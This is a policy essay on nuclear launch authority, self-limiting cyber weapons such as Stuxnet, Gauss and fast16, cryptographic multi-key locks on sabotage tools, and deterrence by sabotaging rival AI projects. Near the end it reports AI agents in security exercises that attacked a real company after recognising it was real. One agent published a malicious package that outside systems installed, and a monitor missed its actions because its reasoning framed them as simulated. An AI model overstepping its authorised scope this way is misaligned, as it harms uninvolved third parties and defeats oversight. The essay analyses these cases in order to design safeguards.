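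*Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in May, argues on psychological grounds that Trump shows many of the traits that may lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely. It calls on Congress and senior officials to prevent him from doing so. The case for requiring a second person's approval needs only some chance that a president will someday judge badly, so it does not depend on predicting one person's behavior from traits observed at a distance, which is unreliable. The paper's appeal to senior officials faces a legal obstacle, because current law gives them no veto.

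Congress did not provide one. It rejected war powers resolutions 15 times (Lapan and Urwitz, 2026, *Congress Won’t Restrain Donald Trump on Iran or Tariffs. The Midterms Can*), and H.R. 669 was still in committee in the summer. Under Secretary Elbridge Colby testified that the Pentagon was "increasing" the nuclear options available to the president (quoted in Klippenstein, 2026, *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*). By November, more than 200 organizations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*). Democrats, who sponsored the bills, won both houses that month, but they will have to reintroduce the bills in January 2027, and Trump could veto them.

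The war also raised doubts about whether a president would obey such a law. The War Powers Resolution generally gives a president 60 days to end hostilities that Congress has not authorized. On May 1, Trump told Congress that the deadline did not apply because hostilities had "terminated", but he also made clear that the war might be far from over, according to PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026). In *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026), Finucane and Bridgeman accused him of defying Congress.

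A required certificate might work better. Officers can't easily judge whether hostilities have legally ended, but the officer in the war room could see whether the attorney general had signed the certificate. A president could still call the law unconstitutional and order the officer to ignore it, but the officer would at least have a statute to cite.

### A human must decide

Governments have found it easier to agree that a machine should not make the decision. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American policy already required a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out those decisions requires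 positive human action.

These commitments require little change in practice, because they rule out a system that launches by itself, which neither country is known to have. The 2024 statement set up no inspections, and it does not limit AI in warning, intelligence or planning. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher, who worked on the American side of the commitment, thinks AI is most likely to enter the nuclear system in these areas. She sees inaccurate information as the main danger. A president could approve a strike within minutes because of a false warning from an AI system without violating the commitment.

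Human control does not require more than one human, so the statement is as consistent with sole authority as with any of the proposals for a second key.

The May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi does not seem to have turned the principle into detailed rules. Six months later, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) was still calling for agreements that would turn "a broad political principle into operational safeguards". One useful rule might forbid AI systems from merging the independent warning sources. Each side could adopt such a rule alone, but would find it hard to prove its compliance to the other.

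## Limits built into cyber weapons

A cyber sabotage tool can examine the computer it has reached and do nothing if it is the wrong one, whereas a nuclear warhead destroys whatever is nearby when it detonates. The tool's programmers can therefore limit the damage even after they have lost contact with it, by restricting where it spreads, where it does harm and how long it runs.

One of these limits can hold while another fails. A worm, a program that copies itself between computers, may reach dozens of countries and still damage equipment in only one building. Stuxnet came close to that. When security researchers discovered it in June 2010, it had been sabotaging uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. By most accounts the United States and Israel built it, though neither has officially said so.

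### Stuxnet's three limits

The control computers at Natanz had no internet connection, so Stuxnet traveled partly on USB sticks. Once a stick had infected three computers, the worm deleted its files from the stick.

This limited how many computers each stick could infect, but not the total number infected. Suppose every newly infected computer passes the worm to one clean stick, and every stick infects three computers. One infected computer then leads to three, those three to nine, and the tenth round adds 59,049. With a cap of three, the spread is certain to die out only if there is less than one newly infected stick for every three infected computers. Stuxnet could also spread across local networks, where the cap did not apply.

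The limit on harm was much tighter. The payload, the part of the worm that did the damage, acted only if it found a particular model of industrial controller connected to particular motor drives in a particular layout. On any other computer it stayed encrypted and idle. *Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War* (Farwell and Rohozinski, 2011) traces the drives to two manufacturers, one in Iran and one in Finland.

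Even at Natanz the worm did less damage than it could have. *To kill a centrifuge*, by Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, describes an attack that ran about once a month. In one run it sped the centrifuges up from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. In the next it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. The attackers left the plant's protection system working, although they already had code that could disable it. Langner concludes that they wanted to wear the machines out and confuse the engineers. Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock, so he doubts that destroying all the running centrifuges at once would have delayed the program any longer.

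Stuxnet's limit on time was its loosest. According to *The Day The Stuxnet Died*, published on Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, the worm stopped infecting USB sticks on June 24, 2012. That date, often called Stuxnet's expiry date, applied to only one of the ways it spread. Another stopped working on June 1, 2011, and a third could have continued until 2030. Kaspersky's researchers took the dates as a sign that the attackers expected to update the worm by mid-2011 and to retire or replace it a year later.

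By early 2011 Stuxnet had infected more than 60,000 computers, over half of them in Iran, according to Farwell and Rohozinski. The rest were in countries including India, Indonesia, China, the United States and Germany. Siemens, which made the controllers, acknowledged that the worm had reached 14 industrial plants inside and outside Iran. The only known physical destruction was at Natanz, where the number of working centrifuges fell by 23% between mid-2009 and mid-2010. Stuxnet may have caused that fall, although Iran's centrifuges often broke without it.

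Stuxnet left nearly all the computers it infected outside Natanz unharmed. But it crashed some of them, which is how it was discovered, according to *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, by the journalist Kim Zetter in Zero Day. Thousands of owners also had to remove a foreign government's weapon from their computers.

### Lawyers or secrecy

*Richard Clarke Says Stuxnet was a U.S. Operation* (Goldsmith, 2012) quotes an interview in which Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, describes the worm's checks. Stuxnet looked for industrial control software, then for Siemens software, then for a specific Siemens package, and finally for a motor from one of two companies. Clarke said that only Natanz would pass all four checks. He had sat through many meetings about covert action in which government lawyers tried to confine the effects to the target,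 and he inferred that they had done the same with Stuxnet.

Clarke also believed that the lawyers had insisted on a time limit and that "somehow it didn't work". He was probably wrong that it failed, because Goldsmith quoted the interview in March 2012, three months before the USB limit took effect. The limit came too late to be much use, since the worm had reached 60,000 computers within about 19 months of the first known wave of infections in June 2009.

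The attackers' need to keep the worm hidden explains the limits just as well. They had to cause damage repeatedly over months to slow Iran's program, and a breakdown elsewhere, such as at an Indian power station, might have led engineers to discover the worm.

Langner's comparison of two versions helps a little in choosing between these explanations. The earlier one, a sample of which reached a public malware database in 2007, could not copy itself, so somebody had to install it or pass along an infected engineering file. The later version spread by itself, perhaps because the attackers had lost access to the right people's computers or wanted to find secret enrichment sites. Langner thinks they had also become less worried about discovery. Yet they kept the limit on harm when they loosened the limit on spreading, which they would have had less reason to do if the limit on harm served only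 secrecy.

That slightly favors Clarke. But the limits may have had a technical reason. Code written to break centrifuges would serve no purpose in a bottling plant, so the programmers had to identify the right equipment for the sabotage to work at all, whatever the lawyers wanted.

### A payload that only its target could open

Anyone who captured the Stuxnet worm could study its checks and work out which plant they described. The designers of Gauss, a spying program that Kaspersky revealed in 2012, avoided this drawback.

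Gauss mostly infected computers in Lebanon, where it collected passwords, browsing histories and information about bank customers, according to SecurityWeek. It also carried an encrypted payload. Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* explains that the program tried to decrypt this payload using pieces of text it found on the infected computer, and ran it only if decryption succeeded. Without the right text, the payload was unreadable. Kaspersky's researchers could not break the encryption and asked cryptographers for help.

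This resembles Bellovin's second hypothesis about permissive action links (PALs), in which a stolen weapon lacks information it needs. But a PAL code comes from somebody with authority over the weapon, whereas the key to Gauss's payload came from the target computer, so the payload would open there whether or not anyone had approved its use.

The encryption also hid the limit from everyone else, so an infected bank could not tell whether the payload would erase its records or do nothing. A government that wanted to reassure the bank would have had to reveal the target. The encryption protected bystanders only from the payload, since the rest of Gauss stole data from whoever it infected.

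### Wrong answers from a working computer

In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne disclosed fast16, a sabotage tool with core components from 2005. The company's research arm, SentinelLABS, reported in *fast16* (2026) that the tool altered the results of high-precision calculation software. In May, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed that the affected programs included LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate car crashes and explosions.

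The fast16 tool interfered only with full-scale simulations of high explosives, not with simulations of car crashes, and only once the simulated material had become denser than 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and according to Symantec it reaches 30 only under the compression of an imploding bomb. Above that density, fast16 reduced the pressure the software reported, so a sound bomb design could look like a failure. Symantec also found that the designers had built the tool to spread within the target's network but not beyond it. Symantec's analysis does not describe an expiry date for the tool.

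As with Stuxnet, the limit on harm revealed the target. Before Symantec published, an independent analyst had found the value 19.0, almost certainly the density of uranium, in Fast16's settings. He wrote in Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* that he could not say what the value measured and wondered whether someone might recognize it.

Iran is the most likely target. David Albright, a physicist who studies its nuclear program, told Zero Day that he could not rule out North Korea or possibly Syria, but that the timing and the focus on uranium pointed to Iran. Zero Day also reports evidence that the United States, Israel or another ally made the tool. SentinelLABS dates the tool to five years before Stuxnet, which fits if Stuxnet is dated from its discovery in 2010, but Zero Day points out that the worm was already under development in 2005.

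Nobody has established how much fast16 achieved. Albright thinks engineers would not have noticed results that were 1 to 5 percent too low, and would have wasted time and resources trying to fix a design that may have been sound. Symantec is less sure that the results looked normal, because changing one number can make it inconsistent with others. The tool supported up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its makers added an older version after a newer one. Perhaps the engineers noticed something odd and went back to the older version, and the attackers followed them.

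SentinelLABS calls fast16 a "harbinger" of sabotage against very expensive computing work. The tool left the computers running and corrupted only their results. An engineer who distrusts a result will normally repeat the calculation on another machine, but fast16 spread through the facility so that every machine would give the same wrong answer, a deliberate common-cause failure.

Training a large AI model is also an expensive calculation that nobody can check by hand, so this kind of sabotage is an obvious option for a state that wants to delay a rival without bombing anything. But limiting the harm would be harder. The designers of fast16 could use a physical threshold to separate bomb research from ordinary engineering. AI training has no obvious equivalent, because training a model to plan attacks uses much the same arithmetic as training one to translate medical records. A tool could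 target only one company's computers, but it would then threaten every model the company trained on them.

Undetected errors could also cause harm in places the tool itself never reached. Reversemode's analyst feared that corrupted simulations might lead engineers to build something weaker than they thought. Albright considers this very unlikely for fast16, because the engineers would have kept getting bad results and would not have built anything from them. A slightly damaged AI model, however, might still look good enough to release, and hospitals in countries that had nothing to do with the dispute could end up using it.

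### NotPetya

In June 2017 a worm called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. NotPetya looked like ransomware, which locks up data until the owner pays, but victims had no working way to get their data back.

NotPetya had no effective limit on where it did harm. It ruined computers in Germany, where Stuxnet's payload had stayed idle, as readily as in Ukraine, and it also hit companies in Russia. A White House assessment put the total damage at about $10 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk, which was probably not the target, estimated its own losses at up to $300 million. It had to reinstall some 45,000 personal computers, about three-quarters of the number that Stuxnet had infected worldwide by early 2011.

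### What a discriminating weapon needs

NotPetya hit bystanders, but Bellovin, his fellow computer scientist Susan Landau and the policy scholar Herbert Lin argued in a paper published that same year that cyber weapons don't have to. They wrote that a weapon can discriminate only if its users can direct it at explicitly designated targets and it minimizes significant harm to everything else.

To meet the first condition, attackers need enough information to distinguish the target from every similar system. A network address is a start, but the weapon should also check the equipment it finds against a detailed description, ideally one that includes serial numbers. If the weapon is a worm, it must also spread without causing damage, because a program that copies itself too fast can clog a network without running any payload. The Morris worm, one of the first on the internet, did this in 1988.

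The second condition is harder to meet, because attackers may not know what else depends on the target. A foreign ministry's mail server, for example, may also carry the health ministry's mail. Corrupting a computer can do more harm to the systems connected to it than destroying it would, because those systems are often programmed to cope with a lost connection but may go on using false data from one that still works.

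Bellovin, Landau and Lin also discuss marking hospitals and other protected systems with a digital label that a weapon could recognize, much like a red cross on a roof. They warn that an army could put the label on its own computers, and that a weapon searching for labels might reveal itself to the defenders.

Dave Aitel, a security researcher who once worked for the National Security Agency, criticized a draft in *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016). His main complaint was that it put spying and sabotage under one definition, which left it unclear whether something like Gauss is a weapon. The published paper distinguishes the two but still counts stealing data among the things a weapon's payload can do. Aitel also thought network addresses were poor markers of a target, because several people may share one and it may belong to someone else the next day. The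 published paper concedes much of this in its notes. Aitel would rather defend or disconnect hospital computers than label them.

Bellovin, Landau and Lin disagreed with Aitel most about copying. A cyber weapon is not destroyed when it is used, so the three worried that the victim or a third party could capture it and use it against others. They suggested encrypting it, as the makers of Gauss had, or telling potential victims afterward which security holes it used. Aitel replied that this had not happened. He said that nobody had built another Stuxnet from the original code, and that a copy of a weapon that needs such detailed knowledge of one target should be of little use against another.

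Langner best answers that last point. Stuxnet's details fitted one plant, but he thinks attackers could use the same tactics against many others. Copying the code has also become easier. *How the mighty have fallen* (Amir, 2026) reported in September that a reconstruction of Stuxnet's source code, apparently made with the help of AI, had appeared publicly on GitHub. This doesn't refute Aitel, who asked for cases of real harm, and defenders have had 16 years to fix the holes that Stuxnet used. But anyone with readable code can delete the expiry date and the checks on the target. Of the limits described here, only encryption like that in Gauss would also hinder a copier.

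### Rules for careful operators

Five years after his review, Aitel helped write a set of rules for states that will continue to hack each other. In *Responsible Cyber Offense*, Adams, Aitel and colleagues (2021) propose that governments test their tools on simulated networks before using them and choose targets individually. Under their rules, a worm should have clear boundaries, check its surroundings before acting, and include a kill switch that lets an operator stop it at any time. They also want political approval for operations, technical review, and logs of what each operator did.

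Adams and colleagues contrast two spying campaigns to show what the rules would change. Russian hackers who got into thousands of organizations through the software company SolarWinds disabled almost all their back doors without using them. Chinese hackers who exploited Microsoft Exchange, an email program, left back doors on hundreds of thousands of servers, with passwords that criminals could easily guess. Adams and colleagues think Russia and China might accept limits on the second kind of behavior, because they could keep spying. Outside experts could also examine the leftover code and document who had been careless.

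A kill switch is harder to provide than an expiry date because the operator has to reach the worm, and Stuxnet worked on a network with no internet connection. An expiry date needs no contact, but programmers have to choose it before they know how the worm will behave. A sensible design might have both. Either could stop the worm too early, particularly if the defenders discover the kill switch and use it themselves.

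Precise targeting can also make a weapon fail when its target changes. Langner points out that Iran changed the number of centrifuges in each group at Natanz, which would have made the earlier version of Stuxnet useless. The makers of fast16 had to keep up with new versions of the simulation software. This is the always/never dilemma again, but a state can usually accept a failed act of sabotage, since failure leaves it no worse off than if it had waited.

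Written from the victim's perspective, *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (Herpig, 2025), published by the European think tank interface in December, lists seven "red flags" that mark a state's operation as irresponsible and justify a firm response. The seventh is a lack or loss of operational control. A government may cause it by giving an agency too much freedom or by hiring contractors it doesn't supervise. Operators may cause it by releasing a worm without a reliable kill switch, using AI-written code that nobody has reviewed, or leaving behind tools that criminals can pick up.

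Herpig's flag covers who controls a weapon as well as how it is designed. A perfectly targeted tool would still be flagged if an unsupervised contractor decided when to use it. Herpig also gives governments a reason to respond to carelessness before it causes a disaster on the scale of NotPetya. However, many of these faults are visible only to people inside the operation, because a victim can examine captured code for a kill switch but cannot examine the orders behind it.

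### The case for looser limits

Some analysts think Western states already restrain themselves too much. In November 2025 Stefan Soesanto and Wiktoria Gajos urged them to learn from Ukraine's cyber campaign against Russia and become "responsibly irresponsible". They considered banks, internet providers and supermarkets too tempting as targets to leave alone in wartime, and they wanted governments to use volunteer hackers.

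Kubo Mačák (2025), a law professor who formerly advised the International Committee of the Red Cross, replied three weeks later in *Cyber Warfare and Its Limits*. He points out that the law of war forbids attacks on civilian objects, however tempting they are. Some of the operations that Soesanto and Gajos admire, such as hacking surveillance cameras to follow troops, are probably legal already. He doubts that the others achieve much, and cites Matthew Calabria, a former White House cyber official, who found cyberattacks nearly useless in a long war of attrition.

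Mačák's practical objections to volunteers are strong. Civilians who attack enemy computers may lose their legal protection and become targets. They are hard to control, and some may turn to crime when the war ends. He prefers Estonia's arrangement, in which vetted volunteers belong to a unit within the national defense system.

Mačák acknowledges a gap in the legal argument. Lawyers disagree about how severe the effects of a cyber operation must be before it counts as an "attack". Wrecking a power station would qualify, but closing a bank's website for a day might not. The targeting rules he defends also apply only in armed conflict, so a state that sabotaged a rival's computers in peacetime would face other legal restrictions instead.

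### A careful weapon and a bad decision

Herpig lists Operation Olympic Games, the reported code name for the Stuxnet campaign, among irresponsible operations under the red flag for causing physical destruction, not the one for losing control. On this view, sabotaging the centrifuges was wrong even though the worm spared nearly every other machine it reached. One can disagree, since the alternative might have been an air strike, but that disagreement is about the decision to use the worm rather than how it was built.

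President George W. Bush approved the operation after seeing the results of a test in 2006, according to Zero Day. The worm's checks confirmed that it had reached the right equipment, but they could not confirm that Bush was right to attack it or that Iran would not treat the attack as an act of war. Clarke thought the people attacked would see it as one.

The density threshold in fast16 came closer to testing the reason for an attack. If analysts had mistakenly picked a laboratory that studied only car crashes, the tool would have done nothing. But intelligence agencies also disagreed about the state of Iran's weapons program. An American assessment in 2007 concluded that Iran had halted the program in 2003, while Israeli and German agencies believed it had resumed in 2005. Albright thinks that some research continued on a much smaller scale. The tool could detect a simulated bomb, but somebody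 still had to judge whether a few simulations justified sabotage. Limits of this kind restrict the damage that judgment can cause. Checking the judgment would require something else, such as keys that several officials must supply before the tool can run.

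## Whether a cyber sabotage tool can be locked with several keys

A government can require several keyholders to approve a cyber sabotage tool before it runs, and much of the cryptography for this is decades old. Keeping the lock in place is harder, because anyone who has the tool's source code can delete the lines that check for approval and rebuild it. By contrast, someone who steals a warhead has to get past a permissive action link (PAL) deep in the hardware without ruining the weapon.

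### What a lock on software can't stop

Someone who steals a cyber tool, unlike someone who steals a warhead, can make as many copies as he likes. He may not even need to steal it. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe the technology behind physical weapons as restricted in many cases and the technology behind cyberattacks as widespread in most. In *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*, Lin concludes that governments have few choke points at which to control cyber weapons, and notes that high school students have been breaking into computers for years.

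In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA). According to *Post-Snowden Efforts to Secure N.S.A. Data Fell Short, Report Says* (Savage, 2017), the group later put some of the tools online, where they became the basis of an attack that spread around the world in May 2017. An approval check inside the tools would have restrained the NSA's own operators, but anyone skilled enough to adapt the tools could probably have removed it. Encrypting the stored tools would have helped more, unless the thieves had also obtained the key or an unencrypted copy.

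The NSA introduced a two-person rule for the rooms where it kept its computers after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its files in 2013. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) found that the agency had only partially put the rule into effect. Auditors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. The office finished the report in the same month as the Shadow Brokers' announcement. The public record does not establish how the group got the tools, so these findings don't explain the theft.

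A lock on software therefore mainly restrains an honest organization and its hurried members. It can stop an operator who assumes someone else got permission, or a team that reuses a tool approved for a different job. An agency can extend this protection by giving operators only locked copies and keeping the source code with a separate team, but it must then trust that team.

### Splitting the number 7

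The simplest way to share control of a code is to give each of two people half of it. But then both people must be available to use it, and knowing one half makes the full code much easier to guess. Someone who knows six digits of a 12-digit code has a million possibilities left to try instead of a trillion.

Secret sharing avoids both problems. Suppose the number 7 unlocks a tool, and any two of three officials should be able to recover it. The agency picks a random number, in this case 3, and uses the formula f(x) = 7 + 3x. It does all the arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Each official receives one value of the formula, called a share:

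- f(1) = 7 + 3 = 10
- f(2) = 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2
- f(3) = 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves 5

The formula describes a line, and two points determine a line. If the first two officials compare shares, they see the value change by −8 in one step, from 10 to 2, which is the same as a change of 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from 10 gives 10 − 3 = 7, the secret. The second and third officials see the value go from 2 to 5, so the change is also 3. Going back two steps from 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is again 7 modulo 11.

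One official alone learns nothing about the secret. The first official knows only that the secret plus the random number makes 10. The secret could be 0 if the random number were 10, 1 if it were 9, and so on through all eleven possibilities. Because the agency chose the random number blindly, all eleven are equally likely, as they are for a stranger.

This secret has only eleven possible values, so anyone could guess it. Real systems replace 11 with a prime number dozens of digits long. To require three officials instead of two, the agency adds an x² term with another random number, because three points are needed to determine that kind of curve. The same method works for any k-of-n rule.

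The weakness of secret sharing is that whoever combines the shares has the complete secret and can keep it, and can then open that tool again without anyone's approval. The agency could use a new secret for every tool and every operation, but an unlocked copy of the tool would still work.

### Approving without rebuilding the key

A threshold signature lets keyholders approve an action without assembling the key. Each keyholder uses a share of the key to partially sign a particular order, and enough partial signatures combine into one digital signature. The tool or server can check it with only the public key, as with any digital signature.

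The same small numbers show how this can work. Suppose the order is the number 4. Its valid signature is the secret times the order, 7 × 4 = 28, which leaves 6 when divided by 11. The first two officials can produce that 6 without working out the 7. For this pair, the secret is twice the first share minus the second, since 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which leaves 7. So the first official computes 2 × 10 × 4 = 80, which leaves 3, and the second computes −2 × 4 = −8, which also leaves 3. They publish only these results, which add up to 6.

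This toy version isn't secure, because anyone could divide the signature by the order and recover the secret. Real schemes use a kind of arithmetic in which nobody knows a practical way to do that division. The officials' computers can also create the shares jointly, so the complete key never exists.

The signature is valid only for the order that the keyholders signed. If the order names a version of the tool, a target, a permitted effect and an expiry date, nobody can change any of these and reuse the approval. Many threshold signatures don't show which keyholders took part, so an agency that wants to investigate a bad decision would need a separate record, or could require two ordinary signatures instead.

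A signature also protects the tool only as well as the software that checks it, which makes it similar to the gate in Bellovin's first hypothesis about PALs. Encrypting the tool and splitting the key among several people is closer to his second hypothesis. An agency could use both methods, with encryption to protect the stored tool and signatures to control what operators do with it.

### Four places for the lock

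The lock could be placed on the stored tool or on the control server, the computer operators use to send the tool instructions. It could also depend on the target, or apply only to the final command that does the damage.

| Where the lock sits | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Stored tool | A thief who copies only the encrypted file | Anyone with the source code or an unlocked copy |
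| Control server | An operator who sends commands without approval | Someone who uses another server, or a tool that needs no commands |
| Named target | Use against any system outside the approval | An attack on a target that analysts identified wrongly |
| Final destructive command | Sabotage that officials have not yet approved | Harm from the break-in itself |

Locking the tool in storage gives the least control after release, because once the keyholders have unlocked it for one operation, the operators can use it in another unless something else prevents them.

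The control server is a better place for a lock meant to restrain an agency's own staff, because the agency keeps control of the server. A lock there also covers attacks that involve no special tool. Lin points out that a person with remote access to a computer can sometimes do the damage by hand. But whoever administers the server could switch off the lock, so no single administrator should be able to change it. The server also must not store enough shares to approve an order by itself, or the lock would provide no more protection than the one on Minuteman missiles did before 1977.

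Tying the lock to the target limits the damage if the tool escapes. The Gauss malware did this by deriving the key to its payload from the infected computer. A designer could compute the key from both the target's data and a secret that the keyholders release. A captured copy would then be readable only on the target, and only after the keyholders had approved. This protection may end when the payload runs, because the computer then holds it in readable form and the victim may be able to record it.

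A lock on the final command gives officials the most time to reconsider, because operators can break in, study the network and wait for approval. But the lock then sits on the enemy's computer, where defenders can examine it. Waiting may also be dangerous, because a rival that finds the tool may assume an attack has begun even though the keyholders have approved nothing. According to Lin, a victim who discovers an intrusion usually can't tell whether it is meant for spying or destruction.

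### Approvals that run out

An approval should expire, because the reasons for it may change. Putting the expiry date in the signed approval is more flexible than putting it in the tool's code, because the keyholders can renew the approval without anyone rewriting the tool.

If the tool can reach its control server, the agency can also recall it. The tool is safest if it needs a new approval every day and shuts down when none arrives. An enemy could then stop the attack by cutting the connection, but a state can usually accept that. Any one keyholder should be able to send a stop order, much as a single Minuteman crew can inhibit a launch.

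Withdrawing approval is nearly impossible once the tool is inside a disconnected target. At Natanz, a stop order would have had to travel the way Stuxnet did, partly on USB sticks, with no guarantee of reaching every copy. The remaining safeguard is an expiry date on the approval. Stuxnet's later version attacked about once a month, so a one-week approval would have expired before the second attack, while a one-year approval would have allowed about twelve, even if officials had changed their minds after the first. The tool would also have had to rely on the infected computer's clock, which may be wrong or may be turned back by the victim.

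Recalling a cyber sabotage tool can't undo the damage it has already done either. Deleting Stuxnet, for example, would not have mended a broken centrifuge. The National Academies describe the direct effects of cyberattacks as often highly reversible within a short time, which is true of a blocked website but not of broken equipment.

### Dual authorization in practice

Two-person control of computer commands is already a standard security measure. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, lists it as AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization", in its catalog of security controls. Two authorized people must approve a command before the system carries it out. NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also tells them to consider the risks of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate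 response. Those risks are a good reason not to require two approvals for an emergency shutdown, but they rarely apply to planned sabotage.

Each organization decides which commands the control covers, so an agency could adopt AC-3(2) and leave its most dangerous tools off the list.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft that describes security that could plausibly withstand the most capable states. It applies multi-person control to the weights of advanced AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. At least one of the people approving an operation on the weights must be a custodian with the highest of five clearance levels. The system enforces multi-person control by splitting cryptographic secrets or by requiring several people to approve each request.

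Model weights are a good comparison because a thief could also copy them and use them without the owner's permission. The draft therefore calls for both approvals and a physical limit on how fast data can leave the protected computers, so that stealing a large model would take too long even if other defenses failed. That limit would do little to protect a sabotage tool, which can be small enough to copy quickly. Stuxnet was about half a megabyte, smaller than many photographs.

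Thiergart and colleagues also warn about composition attacks, in which someone combines individually authorized operations to smuggle out data. Sabotage could work the same way. Keyholders might separately approve a network scan, a password change and a software update without seeing that together these would shut down a power station. Keyholders therefore need to approve the whole plan, including its intended effect.

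### AI agents and the wrong company

Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that the AI company Anthropic said in November 2025 it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. An AI agent can take so many steps that people can't sensibly approve each one. It can also write new tools as it goes, which a lock on stored tools would not cover.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. The exercises, built by an outside partner, required a model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. None of the instructions specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

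In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real company's website. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it in four runs. The model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In every run it eventually recognized that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and the network did not block its access.

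Somebody had approved an attack in this case, but on a company that did not exist. More keyholders would not have helped if they had all approved the same name, a common-cause failure. Approval must be tied to a target verified to be real. The signed order should identify the target by details no other system shares, and someone outside the attack team should check that those details belong to the organization the keyholders have in mind. An order for an exercise should list only the exercise's own machines.

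Equipment that the agent can't alter should then block everything else, because instructions alone are unreliable. In another of the exercises, Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, which keyholders would have needed 31 hours to approve at one a minute. It wrote a malicious software package and published it in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later replayed parts of the run with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A control server that passed traffic only to approved addresses would have blocked the upload however the model interpreted its instructions.

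The check on the target also should not depend on the agent's own account of it. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the surroundings as simulated. The monitor flagged about half when Anthropic showed it only the messages, commands and results, without that reasoning.

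## How a strike on a foreign AI data center would be decided

Iranian drones struck two of Amazon's data centers in March 2026. That August, a Washington think tank recommended that the United States rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing advanced AI.

### From spying to bombing

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a ladder of increasingly hostile acts. At the bottom, spies read a rival developer's messages to learn what to target. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers quietly spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants come after that, followed by physical attacks on data centers and finally wider hostilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls physical attacks "likely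 unnecessary" and recommends that states prepare more cyberattacks instead, because some of these leave few signs and cause little diplomatic trouble.

The argument, as Delaney restates it in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, depends on a prediction that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone builds superintelligence, and will therefore use force to prevent it. Superintelligence here means AI that exceeds people in every strategically important domain. If every government expects its rivals to use force, none should try to race ahead.

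A two-person rule prevents an action unless both people agree to it. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by contrast, a state can expect sabotage if even one rival considers its project too dangerous. If three rivals watch a harmless project and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to attack it, the chance that at least one attacks is about 27%. Each government could reduce its own 10% by requiring more people to approve an attack, but it cannot impose that requirement on its rivals.

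Critics doubt that states would know when to act. A missile launch is a definite event, but nobody has agreed how capable a model must be, or how much of its own research it must do, before a rival may attack it. A government that doesn't know where the line is can cross it by accident. Progress is also hard to see from outside, since a satellite can photograph a building and its power lines but not the model in training there. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize both problems and want states to spell out the escalation ladder in advance. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was keeping to agreed limits. Inspections would help a great deal but would require cooperation from a rival that may have something to hide.

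Escalation is probably the most serious objection. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes MAIM as a "hyperactive" form of mutual assured destruction, with a constant danger of preemption. Even the lower steps of the ladder carry some of this danger. Hendrycks and colleagues see the unpredictability of training runs as useful cover for sabotage, but a government whose run fails for ordinary reasons may also blame a rival. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, in which participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself.

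### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

On February 28, 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at several Gulf states, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*. The next day, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Fortune (2026) reported that a drone also damaged a third site, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby.

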